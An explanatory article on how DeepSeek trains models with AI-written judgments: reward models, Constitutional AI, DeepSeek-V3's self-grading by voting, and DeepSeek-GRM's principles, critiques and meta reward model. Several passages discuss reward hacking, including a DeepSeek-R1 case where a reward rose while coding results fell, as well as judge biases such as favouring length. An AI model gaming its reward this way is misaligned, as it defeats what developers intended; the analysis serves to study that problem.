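# DeepSeek's use of self-generated principles and critiques as reward signals

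## What does a reward model do, and why write its criteria down?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since late 2024 it has trained these models partly on judgments written by a language model. In the most explicit version, the judging model reads a user's query and some candidate answers, writes criteria for a good answer to that query (the principles), assesses the answers against them (the critique) and then scores each one (the verdict). Training then favours the answers that scored well. The company began with a simpler form, in which DeepSeek-V3 voted on its own answers. In 2025 its researchers published self-principled critique tuning (SPCT), a way to train a judge to write better principles and critiques.

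### Where rewards come from

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but not especially good at answering people. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes an answer to a prompt. Some procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward is the only information the algorithm gets about an answer's quality. If bad answers can earn high rewards, the policy model tends to produce more of them, which is known as reward hacking.

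In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often produce the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company has the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, and checks it against the known result. It checks solutions to exercises from the programming site LeetCode with a compiler and test cases. DeepSeek uses such rules wherever it can because they leave a policy model little room for manipulation. For reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason step by step, its researchers used no learned reward model because they had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

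A compiler can't check an essay or advice on whether to leave a job. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation in the same class, since neither has a correct answer that a program could look up. Such tasks still need a good reward, because models tend to produce fluent but poor prose when developers optimise them without a verifier, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes. For creative writing, DeepSeek-V3's developers therefore used a reward model, a second model that reads the question and the answer and scores the answer.

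### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Most reward models have learned from people's choices. People can more easily say which of two essays is better than whether one deserves 6.8 or 7.1. A preference label records such a choice. The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows how these labels are used in training. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which a model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each prompt yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy model on its scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained model. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

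The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank chess players. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of winning depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In training, the model's error on each pair, called the loss, is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the preferred answer already has the higher score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this loss from the formula by finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

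Suppose a user wants advice on asking for a raise, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The gap of 1 gives a predicted chance of $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, that a person prefers A. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large. If 73 in 100 labellers prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so the model learns a narrower gap when people disagree more. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and a score of 2.0 means nothing without another answer's score to compare it with.

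The label records that A won but not why. A may have been more accurate, kinder or simply longer, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of pairs which of these properties earns a higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, says more bluntly that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one. If such a model favours the wrong answers, it gives no stated reasons for a developer to inspect.

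### Numbers, words, or both

A reward model can also give its judgment in words. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SPCT and the judge DeepSeek-GRM, sorts reward models by what they output. A scalar model gives only a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and gives a number, usually from a separate component. A generative reward model (GRM) gives only text, and a program extracts the scores from it.

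Liu and colleagues also distinguish pointwise scoring, which gives each answer its own score, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two. A pairwise judge cannot easily rate a single answer and needs extra techniques to handle more than two. The two distinctions are independent, and the paper gives an example of every combination.

| Output | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley–Terry reward model | PairRM, where the sign of one number decides between two answers |
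| Semi-scalar | CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a score | LLM-as-a-Judge, with the probability of its choice used as the score |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM | LLM-as-a-Judge, a language model prompted to compare two answers |

DeepSeek-GRM writes a whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer, and it handles one answer, two or many in the same format.

The type of output matters most when a developer is willing to use more computation to get a better judgment. One obvious way is to run the reward model several times on the same query and answer, then combine the results. This barely helps with a scalar model, which repeats the same calculation each time. If it scores an answer 2.0, eight runs also average 2.0, even if that score is wrong. A generative model samples its words with some randomness, so one run may focus on a factual error and another on a missing step, and their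 scores can differ as a result. Adding the scores can cancel some of the errors specific to a single run, and it can separate two answers that one run had tied at 7.

A critique helps repeated sampling only if the score depends on what the critique says. Liu and colleagues built CLoud and DeepSeek-GRM, which both write critiques, on the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, and measured how often each picked the best answer across several test sets. With one sample, CLoud was slightly ahead, at 68.5% against 67.9%. With eight samples, CLoud reached 68.8% and DeepSeek-GRM reached 70.6%. CLoud's critiques varied a good deal from run to run, but the scores it gave hardly changed.

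Lambert says people who use language models as judges often turn the randomness down to zero so that ratings vary less. This makes a judge's ratings consistent, but not necessarily correct. DeepSeek instead keeps the variation and averages the ratings.

Scalar models take much less compute to run because they write nothing. In the same experiments, a Bradley–Terry model also did better on a test of answers with verifiable correctness, scoring 66.7% against 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM without repeated sampling. On RMB, a broader benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM did better, scoring 69.0% against 57.9%. The case for written judgment is therefore strongest on tasks where no rule could supply the reward.

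### Criteria that people wrote

Teachers have long used marking schemes, or rubrics, to set out what they will give marks for. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics for language models back to this practice. In their definition, a rubric states its criteria in plain language, organises them, and divides them into independent parts that different graders can apply with the same result. A scalar reward has none of these properties. Rubrics are also used as rewards in training, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports consistent gains over judges that give one overall impression, in areas including medical reasoning and science questions.

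The idea of letting a model apply written principles to produce training feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and to do it without human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and had language models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticised its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating the process several times, and a fresh model learned from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model produced two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model used one principle to choose between them in a multiple-choice format. Under one such principle, it had to choose the response that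 "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the basic version, the feedback model's probabilities for the two options became the label, so less confident choices counted for less.

This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the team kept 135,296 human comparisons. It trained an ordinary scalar model on both sets to supply the rewards. The written principles shaped the training labels, but the scalar model did not use their text when it scored the policy model's responses. In DeepSeek-GRM, the principles and critique are part of the judgment that produces the score.

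Bai and colleagues also checked whether having a model criticise its answer before revising it made the revision less harmful. It did for small models, but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision was an improvement. The team kept them mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

Anthropic still trains its model, Claude, on a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was moving from a simple list of principles to a detailed document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

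*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) went further by dropping the separate judge. A model based on Meta's Llama 2 70B scored its own answers out of five, using criteria the researchers supplied, and learned from preference pairs built from those scores. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the first round to 20.4% after the third, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later addressed that weakness.

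In both projects, people wrote the criteria and a model applied them. Liu and colleagues object that a constitution written by people is static, limited in scope and possibly biased, so they have the judge write principles to fit each query. With SPCT, the judge first learns from example judgments whose verdicts matched the preference labels. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when its own verdicts match them.

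### Values or reliability

A written principle can have value content, meaning that it settles what counts as good. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a drug with unpleasant side effects. A principle that prioritises the patient's own choice may favour a different answer from one that prioritises caution, however carefully the judge reads. A principle can also make a judge more reliable at applying a standard it already has. For example, "Check that the answer covers every part of the question" doesn't favour autonomy or caution, but it may stop the judge from overlooking a missing paragraph.

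Human labelling can become more reliable without introducing new values. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. The instructions were the same, but taking the majority choice cancelled out some individual mistakes. The researchers agreed with one another on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. This larger increase is harder to interpret, because discussion may have exposed mistakes or led the researchers to adopt a common view of what a good summary is.

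Both effects appear in *Constitutional AI*. When Bai and colleagues found their model too harsh and accusatory, they rewrote the principles to discourage such answers, and its behaviour seemed to improve. In doing so, they were deciding what good conduct looks like. Using all 16 principles instead of repeating a single one made the preference model more robust. This looks more like better measurement, although some of the benefit could have come from differences between the principles.

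"Constitutional AI" also notes that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if these remain hidden. A scalar reward model also contains values, which are implicit in its preference labels. When 16 principles are published, a critic can at least point to the one that seems wrong. When a judge writes new principles for every query, critics have no such list to check in advance, and if the judge is trained to agree with preference labels, those labels may already determine which answer should win.

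## How did DeepSeek-V3 grade its own answers?

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, judged answers using a constitution that DeepSeek has not published. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from three short passages in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. They cover the reward models, V3's accuracy as a judge, and a step DeepSeek calls self-rewarding.

### Rules, a reward model and recorded reasons

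Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate about 1.5 million example responses. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the examples and human annotators checked them. So before V3 graded any answers, it had already learned from ones that people had approved.

The prompts for reinforcement learning came from coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. For each prompt the policy model wrote a group of answers, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

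$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four short stories receive rewards of 8, 7, 7 and 6. Their values of $A_i$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge scores all four one point too high, the values of $A_i$ stay the same. But if the weakest story is also the longest, and the judge gives it two extra points for length, the rewards become 8, 7, 7 and 8, and training promotes the weakest story as strongly as the best.

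Where the fixed rules for mathematics and code did not apply, DeepSeek used a reward model trained from fine-tuned versions of V3. When a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model checked whether the response matched it. For questions with no reference answer, such as requests for a poem, it scored the response using only the question and the response itself.

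DeepSeek's preference data for this reward model was unusual because each example contained both the final reward and the chain of thought, the written reasoning that led to that reward. DeepSeek says this made the reward model more reliable and reduced the risk of reward hacking "in specific tasks", but does not name the tasks or give figures. The idea is plausible because a written reason, such as "B invents a statute", explains the preference, which a label alone does not do.

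The supplement to the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes a case of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws or biases in the reward function instead of doing what people intended. Over roughly 700 training steps, the reward from a later helpfulness reward model rose while the policy model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

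### Votes as feedback

For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used V3 itself as the judge. It describes this as the constitutional AI approach, after Anthropic's method. V3 evaluated answers several times, and DeepSeek used the combined votes as feedback for V3's own training. DeepSeek says that adding "constitutional inputs" let it push the model in the direction the constitution set.

It is unclear what these inputs were. DeepSeek describes the general idea as combining "supplementary information" with a language model that turns it into rewards. The inputs may have been a list of principles like Anthropic's, or a looser mix of instructions and background material.

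DeepSeek also does not say how the votes were used to train the policy model. V3 may have scored each new answer during training. Or it may have judged a set of answers in advance, with the reward model then learning from those judgments. The second method takes much less compute, since V3 does not have to vote on every answer the policy model writes.

DeepSeek-R1's training followed the second arrangement. V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled at random, and DeepSeek averaged the scores. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and it balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset. DeepSeek then trained a scalar reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. It says it built this procedure on "the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline", so V3's own votes may have worked similarly, but that is an inference.

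### One judgment against six

DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A judge scores a point when it picks the better one, so guessing would earn about 50%. The Chat category contains ordinary open-ended requests, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and instructions with subtle differences. The Safety category tests whether a judge prefers refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless requests that use similar words. The Reasoning category pairs correct code and mathematics with incorrect answers.

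| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgment | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

With one judgment, V3 scored slightly higher than the best GPT-4o version that DeepSeek tested and lower than the best Claude version. With a majority vote of six judgments, it scored higher than both on average, but not on Safety. DeepSeek gives no voted scores for GPT-4o or Claude, which might have improved with voting too. It also doesn't explain how it handled three-to-three ties.

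Voting raised the Reasoning score by 4.9 points, nearly half of the total gain. This was the category where DeepSeek needed voting least, because it could check much of its code and mathematics with rules during training. Chat is the category closest to the questions on which V3 gave itself feedback, but its score stayed at 96.9%. That left little room to improve, so the result doesn't show that voting is useless for open-ended questions. The gains of 2.8 points on Chat Hard and 2.5 on Safety are better evidence that it could help there.

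V3 was a good judge by the standards of late 2024 but not the best available. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists a RewardBench score of 93.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a specialised reward model with only 8 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. RewardBench was also a fairly easy test. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has mostly new prompts and usually four answers to choose from.

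A higher score does not guarantee better training either. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy model come from different model families. This is a point in favour of self-grading, because the two are then the same model. However, their experiments used scalar reward models, and a model may be biased towards its own answers.

### The procedure beside Constitutional AI

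DeepSeek borrowed the name of Anthropic's method, but the two procedures match only in part.

| Step | Constitutional AI | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the principles | 16 published principles | Unpublished "constitutional inputs" |
| Prepare the model | It criticises and rewrites its own answers, and a fresh model learns from the revisions | It imitates 1.5 million examples; DeepSeek mentions no rewriting under a constitution |
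| Judge the answers | A separate feedback model picks one of two answers under a randomly drawn principle | V3 evaluates the answers; format unknown |
| Combine judgments | Usually one judgment per pair, with the principle varying between pairs | Several votes; number unknown |
| Produce the reward | A scalar model learns from AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness | Unknown whether the votes are the reward or train a reward model |

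The two companies dealt with different kinds of error. Anthropic varied the principle from one pair to the next, so an oddly worded principle affected only some of the labels. DeepSeek repeated the judgment, which can cancel out mistakes that V3 makes on some readings but not others. Repetition cannot correct a flaw in the constitution, because if the text leads V3 to the wrong answer once, it will probably do so in all six votes.

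Bai and colleagues had already tried repeated judgment on a small scale. On 438 pairs of answers, reasoning step by step made their larger judge models clearly more accurate, and averaging five such judgments improved accuracy slightly more. But a judge that reasoned in writing usually gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a policy model trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Votes can also express doubt, since a split of four to two indicates less confidence than six to zero. This works only if the reward depends on the margin, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether it did.

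### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek has not published the constitution's text or said who wrote it. It reported using a majority of six votes on the RewardBench test, but did not say how many votes it used in training. It also has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the constitution from that of voting.

An experiment called an ablation could separate the effects of the constitution and voting. It would train four copies of the model: one with both, one with only the constitution, one with only voting, and one with neither. If voting alone produced the same behaviour as both together, the constitution would have contributed little. The RewardBench scores show how much voting improves V3's accuracy, but they can't isolate the constitution's effect because DeepSeek does not say whether V3 was given the constitution during the test.

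DeepSeek did run a comparison of this kind for another part of V3's training. It trained DeepSeek-V2.5 with and without data from an early DeepSeek-R1 model. With the R1 data, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens (words or pieces of words). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues varied the number of constitutional principles used for rewriting answers and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. The details of a constitution can evidently matter less than its writers might expect, so the effect of DeepSeek's constitution needs measuring.

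DeepSeek says the method significantly improved V3 in "subjective evaluations", and it reports scores on two benchmarks of open-ended answers. V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 50.5 for DeepSeek-V2.5, and 85.5 on Arena-Hard, against 76.2. But the two models differ in far more than self-grading. V3 has almost three times as many parameters, was newly pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and learned from R1's reasoning. Any of these changes could have produced much of the improvement.

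The benchmarks also don't measure how well V3 follows DeepSeek's constitution. In both, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with another model's, so a high score means that GPT-4 Turbo often chose the first model's answers. If the constitution called for more caution in medical advice and GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose confident answers, V3 could follow its constitution better and still score lower.

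Answer length is a further complication because the original Arena-Hard, unlike AlpacaEval 2.0, does not correct for it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in the same training recipe and found that training with the smallest one raised Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer. Length stayed much more stable with the largest. RewardBench scores did not reliably predict which reward model would give the better Arena-Hard result.

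### Later disclosures

DeepSeek does not appear to have released the constitution since. The closest thing to it is the prompt that V3 used to judge answers for DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* prints this prompt in full. It requires V3 to write its own answer first and to correct mistakes in the two candidates. V3 must then consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that matters. Finally, it chooses one of five verdicts, which range from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better".

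This prompt follows Arena-Hard's format, so DeepSeek trained R1 on criteria similar to those of a benchmark it later used to evaluate the model. A high Arena-Hard score therefore partly shows that R1 learned to meet the benchmark's criteria. If DeepSeek trained V3 on votes made with the same prompt, V3's Arena-Hard score of 85.5 should be interpreted with the same caution.

DeepSeek has disclosed less about its criteria for harmful content. For R1's safety reward model, it collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines", which it did not publish. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a general account for users, DeepSeek says only that it builds special safety data to align its models with human values. The AI Agent Index's *deepseek v3* entry lists "None" under public model specification, the formal documentation of how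 a developer intends its system to behave. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for disclosing the instructions it gives people who create training data. The report also finds that DeepSeek names reinforcement learning as a safety measure without saying which risks this addresses or how well it works.

DeepSeek has published 11 safety standards that V3 applies in the company's chat service. When a conversation contains a word from a watch list, V3 checks the exchange against the standards and names any that the response breaks. The system can then withdraw the response. Some of the standards clearly express values, requiring responses to comply with local policies and laws, align with "universal values" and avoid glorifying "counter-mainstream culture". On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, this filter raised V3's safety score from 67.0%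 to 96.0%, with automatic refusals counting as safe. DeepSeek does not say whether any of these standards were also part of the constitution used to train V3.

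## What does sampling many judgments add?

DeepSeek-V3 graded answers by majority vote over six judgments. DeepSeek-GRM also judges the same answers several times, but it adds up the scores, which Liu and colleagues also call voting. They sample up to 32 judgments per query, each with its own principles and critique. In the most accurate version, a second model discards the weaker half of the judgments.

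### Adding up the scores

If DeepSeek-GRM makes $k$ judgments, the final score of answer $i$ is the sum of the scores it received:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the whole number from 1 to 10 that judgment $j$ gives to answer $i$, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Adding the scores from eight judgments gives totals from 8 to 80, so ties are much rarer than with a single score. The sum also reflects how strongly each judgment favoured an answer. Suppose three judgments score two answers 7–6, 7–6 and 4–9. A majority vote picks the first answer, but the totals are 18 and 21, so the second wins. Summing improves the result if the third judgment found a serious flaw that the others missed, but worsens it if the third judgment was wrong.

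Some evidence favours adding scores over majority voting. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on questions about videos, includes a model that writes a critique and then computes a score. Majority voting over its samples brought no gain, but merging their scores raised its accuracy from 54.5% with one sample to 56.5% with seven.

DeepSeek shuffles the answers before each judgment, because a judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 language models compare pairs of answers twice, once in each order. In the harder version of the test, one model had written all the answers to a question, so they were close in quality. A judge in reinforcement learning has a similar task, since it ranks several answers from one policy model. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini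 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the harder pairs, and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 did so on 47%. Some of these conflicts are random and would occur without the swap.

If a judge tends to favor the first answer it sees and the order never changes, every vote has the same bias. Shuffling the order gives each answer this advantage about equally often, so most of the bias cancels out in the total.

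### Dropping the weaker judgments

A plain sum gives a careless judgment as much weight as a careful one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model to score the judgments themselves. The model, based on Gemma 2 27B, reads the query, the answers, and the principles and critique that DeepSeek-GRM wrote, then outputs one number for the whole judgment.

To train the meta model, the researchers collected judgments from DeepSeek-V2.5 and from DeepSeek-GRM itself. They marked a judgment as correct if it gave the answer labeled as best a higher score than all the others. Including DeepSeek-GRM's own judgments gave the meta model examples of the kinds of mistakes it would later have to detect. The researchers checked only the verdict, so a judgment that reached the right verdict for false reasons still counted as correct.

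In use, DeepSeek-GRM makes $k$ judgments, the meta model scores each one, and only the top-scoring half go into the sum. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a JavaScript function that lists the first terms of a number sequence, and there are two candidate programs. Program 2 is correct. Program 1 differs in a single term, where it adds an extra number and returns 11 instead of 8.

| Judgment | Program 1 | Program 2 | Meta score |
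|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Sum of all three | 20 | 27 | |
| Sum without the first | 12 | 19 | |

In the first judgment, the reward model marked both programs as containing a mistake and scored them equally. In the other two, it was given the programs in reverse order and correctly marked program 2 as right. The meta model gave the first judgment by far the lowest score.

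Dropping the first judgment doesn't change the result here, because a tie adds the same amount to both totals and the margin stays at 7. The filter matters when a bad judgment scores one program higher than the other. If the first judgment had scored the programs 10 and 2, the totals would have been 22 and 21, and the faulty program would have won. Filtering out that judgment would return the totals to 12 and 19.

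### When extra votes help

Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5 = 0.309+0.360+0.168 \approx 0.84$$

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. But if all five judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right on the same 70% of questions as any single judge, so the other four add nothing.

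Language-model judges are much closer to the second case than the size of a panel suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far the errors of nine judges coincided and found an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. If the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for any panel whose errors remain positively correlated.

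Mixing different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges, the panel gave conflicting verdicts on 24.5% of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. DeepSeek-GRM's votes all come from one model, so there is even less reason to expect them to be independent.

With a single model, the gain from voting depends on how its errors are spread over the questions. A judge that is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half would average 70%, as before. Five votes would raise its accuracy to 99.9% on the easy half but lower it to 41% on the hard half, because voting favors the answer the judge gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. Overall accuracy would rise only from 70% to 70.3%.

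Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured this effect. Take a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If the judge's probability $p$ of picking the wrong answer is 0.3, bias contributes 0.09 to the error and variance contributes 0.21. Adding votes tends to move $p$ towards 0 or 1. The variance disappears in either case, but at 1 the judge is always wrong and the whole error is bias.

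Buvanesh and colleagues had two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, judge 128 of their own solutions to each mathematics, coding or puzzle problem. More judging steadily reduced the variance, but the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating from these trends, they estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. On average, even their best method chose a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often than there was one among the 128.

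Unlike these problems, the questions DeepSeek-GRM is mainly meant for don't have correct answers. The same arithmetic applies to judging an essay if "wrong" means disagreeing with the preference label, but it is an open question how much of the error would be bias.

### What voting added on the benchmarks

Liu and colleagues average four results into an overall score. One comes from RewardBench, the set of paired answers on which DeepSeek also tested V3. Two come from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), whose Preference part contains choices made by members of the public and whose Correctness part contains answers that a program can check. The last comes from RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and in some cases the judge must find the best of several answers.

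| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One sampled judgment | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 votes, meta model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 votes, meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

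In a greedy judgment, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes the same judgment every time. Sampling adds some randomness, which makes a single judgment worse but lets the judgments differ, as voting requires.

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. DeepSeek reports an improvement of 4.9 points, from 67.9 to 72.8, measured from one sampled judgment. But a developer who could run only one judgment would use the greedy one, which scores 69.9. From there, 32 votes and the meta model add 2.9 points, and 32 votes alone add 1.1. Much of the gain from voting therefore recovers the 2.0 points lost to random sampling. This is clearest on RMB, where sampling lowers the score from 69.0 to 64.4 and eight votes bring it back to 69.5.

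*VideoRewardBench* also uses greedy judgment as the baseline, and suggests trying to beat it by raising the temperature, which controls randomness, or drawing more samples. An earlier study of reward models for images found that voting didn't help. *VideoRewardBench* attributes this mainly to that study's low temperature of 0.2, which leaves the samples too similar. DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.5.

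The paper's main results table gives an RMB score of 69.0 for 32 votes, which would mean no gain over a greedy judgment, but a more detailed table gives 69.7. The correct figure must be 69.7, because it produces the stated average of 71.0, while 69.0 would give 70.8.

Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because each principle represents one point of view, so many principles cover the range of reasonable views better. Their ablation offers only weak support for this. Without principles, the model scored 67.5 with one greedy judgment and 68.0 with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points. With principles, the gain was 0.7. Principles made the judge better at any number of votes, but measured this way, they hardly changed how much the extra votes helped. The comparison might look different if it started from a single sampled judgment, but the paper doesn't report that score for the version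 without principles.

The meta model raised the score more than voting did. With 32 judgments, keeping the best 16 gave an overall score of 72.8, and keeping the best eight gave 72.7. Keeping only the best one gave 71.5, still above the 71.0 from adding up all 32. The best number to keep depends on the task. Keeping one judgment instead of 16 raised the score on PPE Correctness from 63.2 to 65.2 but lowered it on RMB from 70.3 to 65.2. One good judgment may be enough to recognise a correct solution, while questions of helpfulness and harmlessness seem to benefit from averaging.

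The other generative judges gained less from eight votes than DeepSeek-GRM, which gained 2.7 points. The same model before reinforcement learning gained 1.5, and a pairwise judge with similar training gained 0.6. Using the probability of each choice, instead of counting each choice as a full vote, raised the pairwise judge's gain to 1.1, which also suggests that it is useful to keep the strength of a preference. GPT-4o scored 71.3 without voting, and DeepSeek-GRM surpassed that only with the meta model.

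Voting also helped when the judge had only one answer to assess. ReaLMistake tests whether a judge gives lower scores to answers that contain errors. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2% with a greedy judgment and 74.4% with eight votes, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.3%.

### Many votes or a bigger model?

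Liu and colleagues also compared running a small judge many times with training a larger one. They built judges on several models, the largest being the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and tested them on RewardBench. The 671B judge scored 88.4 with one greedy judgment. The 27B judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, and 89.8 with eight votes and the meta model.

The comparison favours the 27B model because it had more training than the larger judges. DeepSeek lacked the computing resources to train the larger judges fully, so it gave them no reinforcement learning and trained them on only 50,000 sampled judgments. It trained the 27B model on 186,000, then used reinforcement learning on another 237,000 examples. Before reinforcement learning, the 27B model scored 84.5 with one judgment and 85.3 with eight votes, about three points below the 671B judge. DeepSeek could also have used voting with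 the 671B judge, but there is no result for that.

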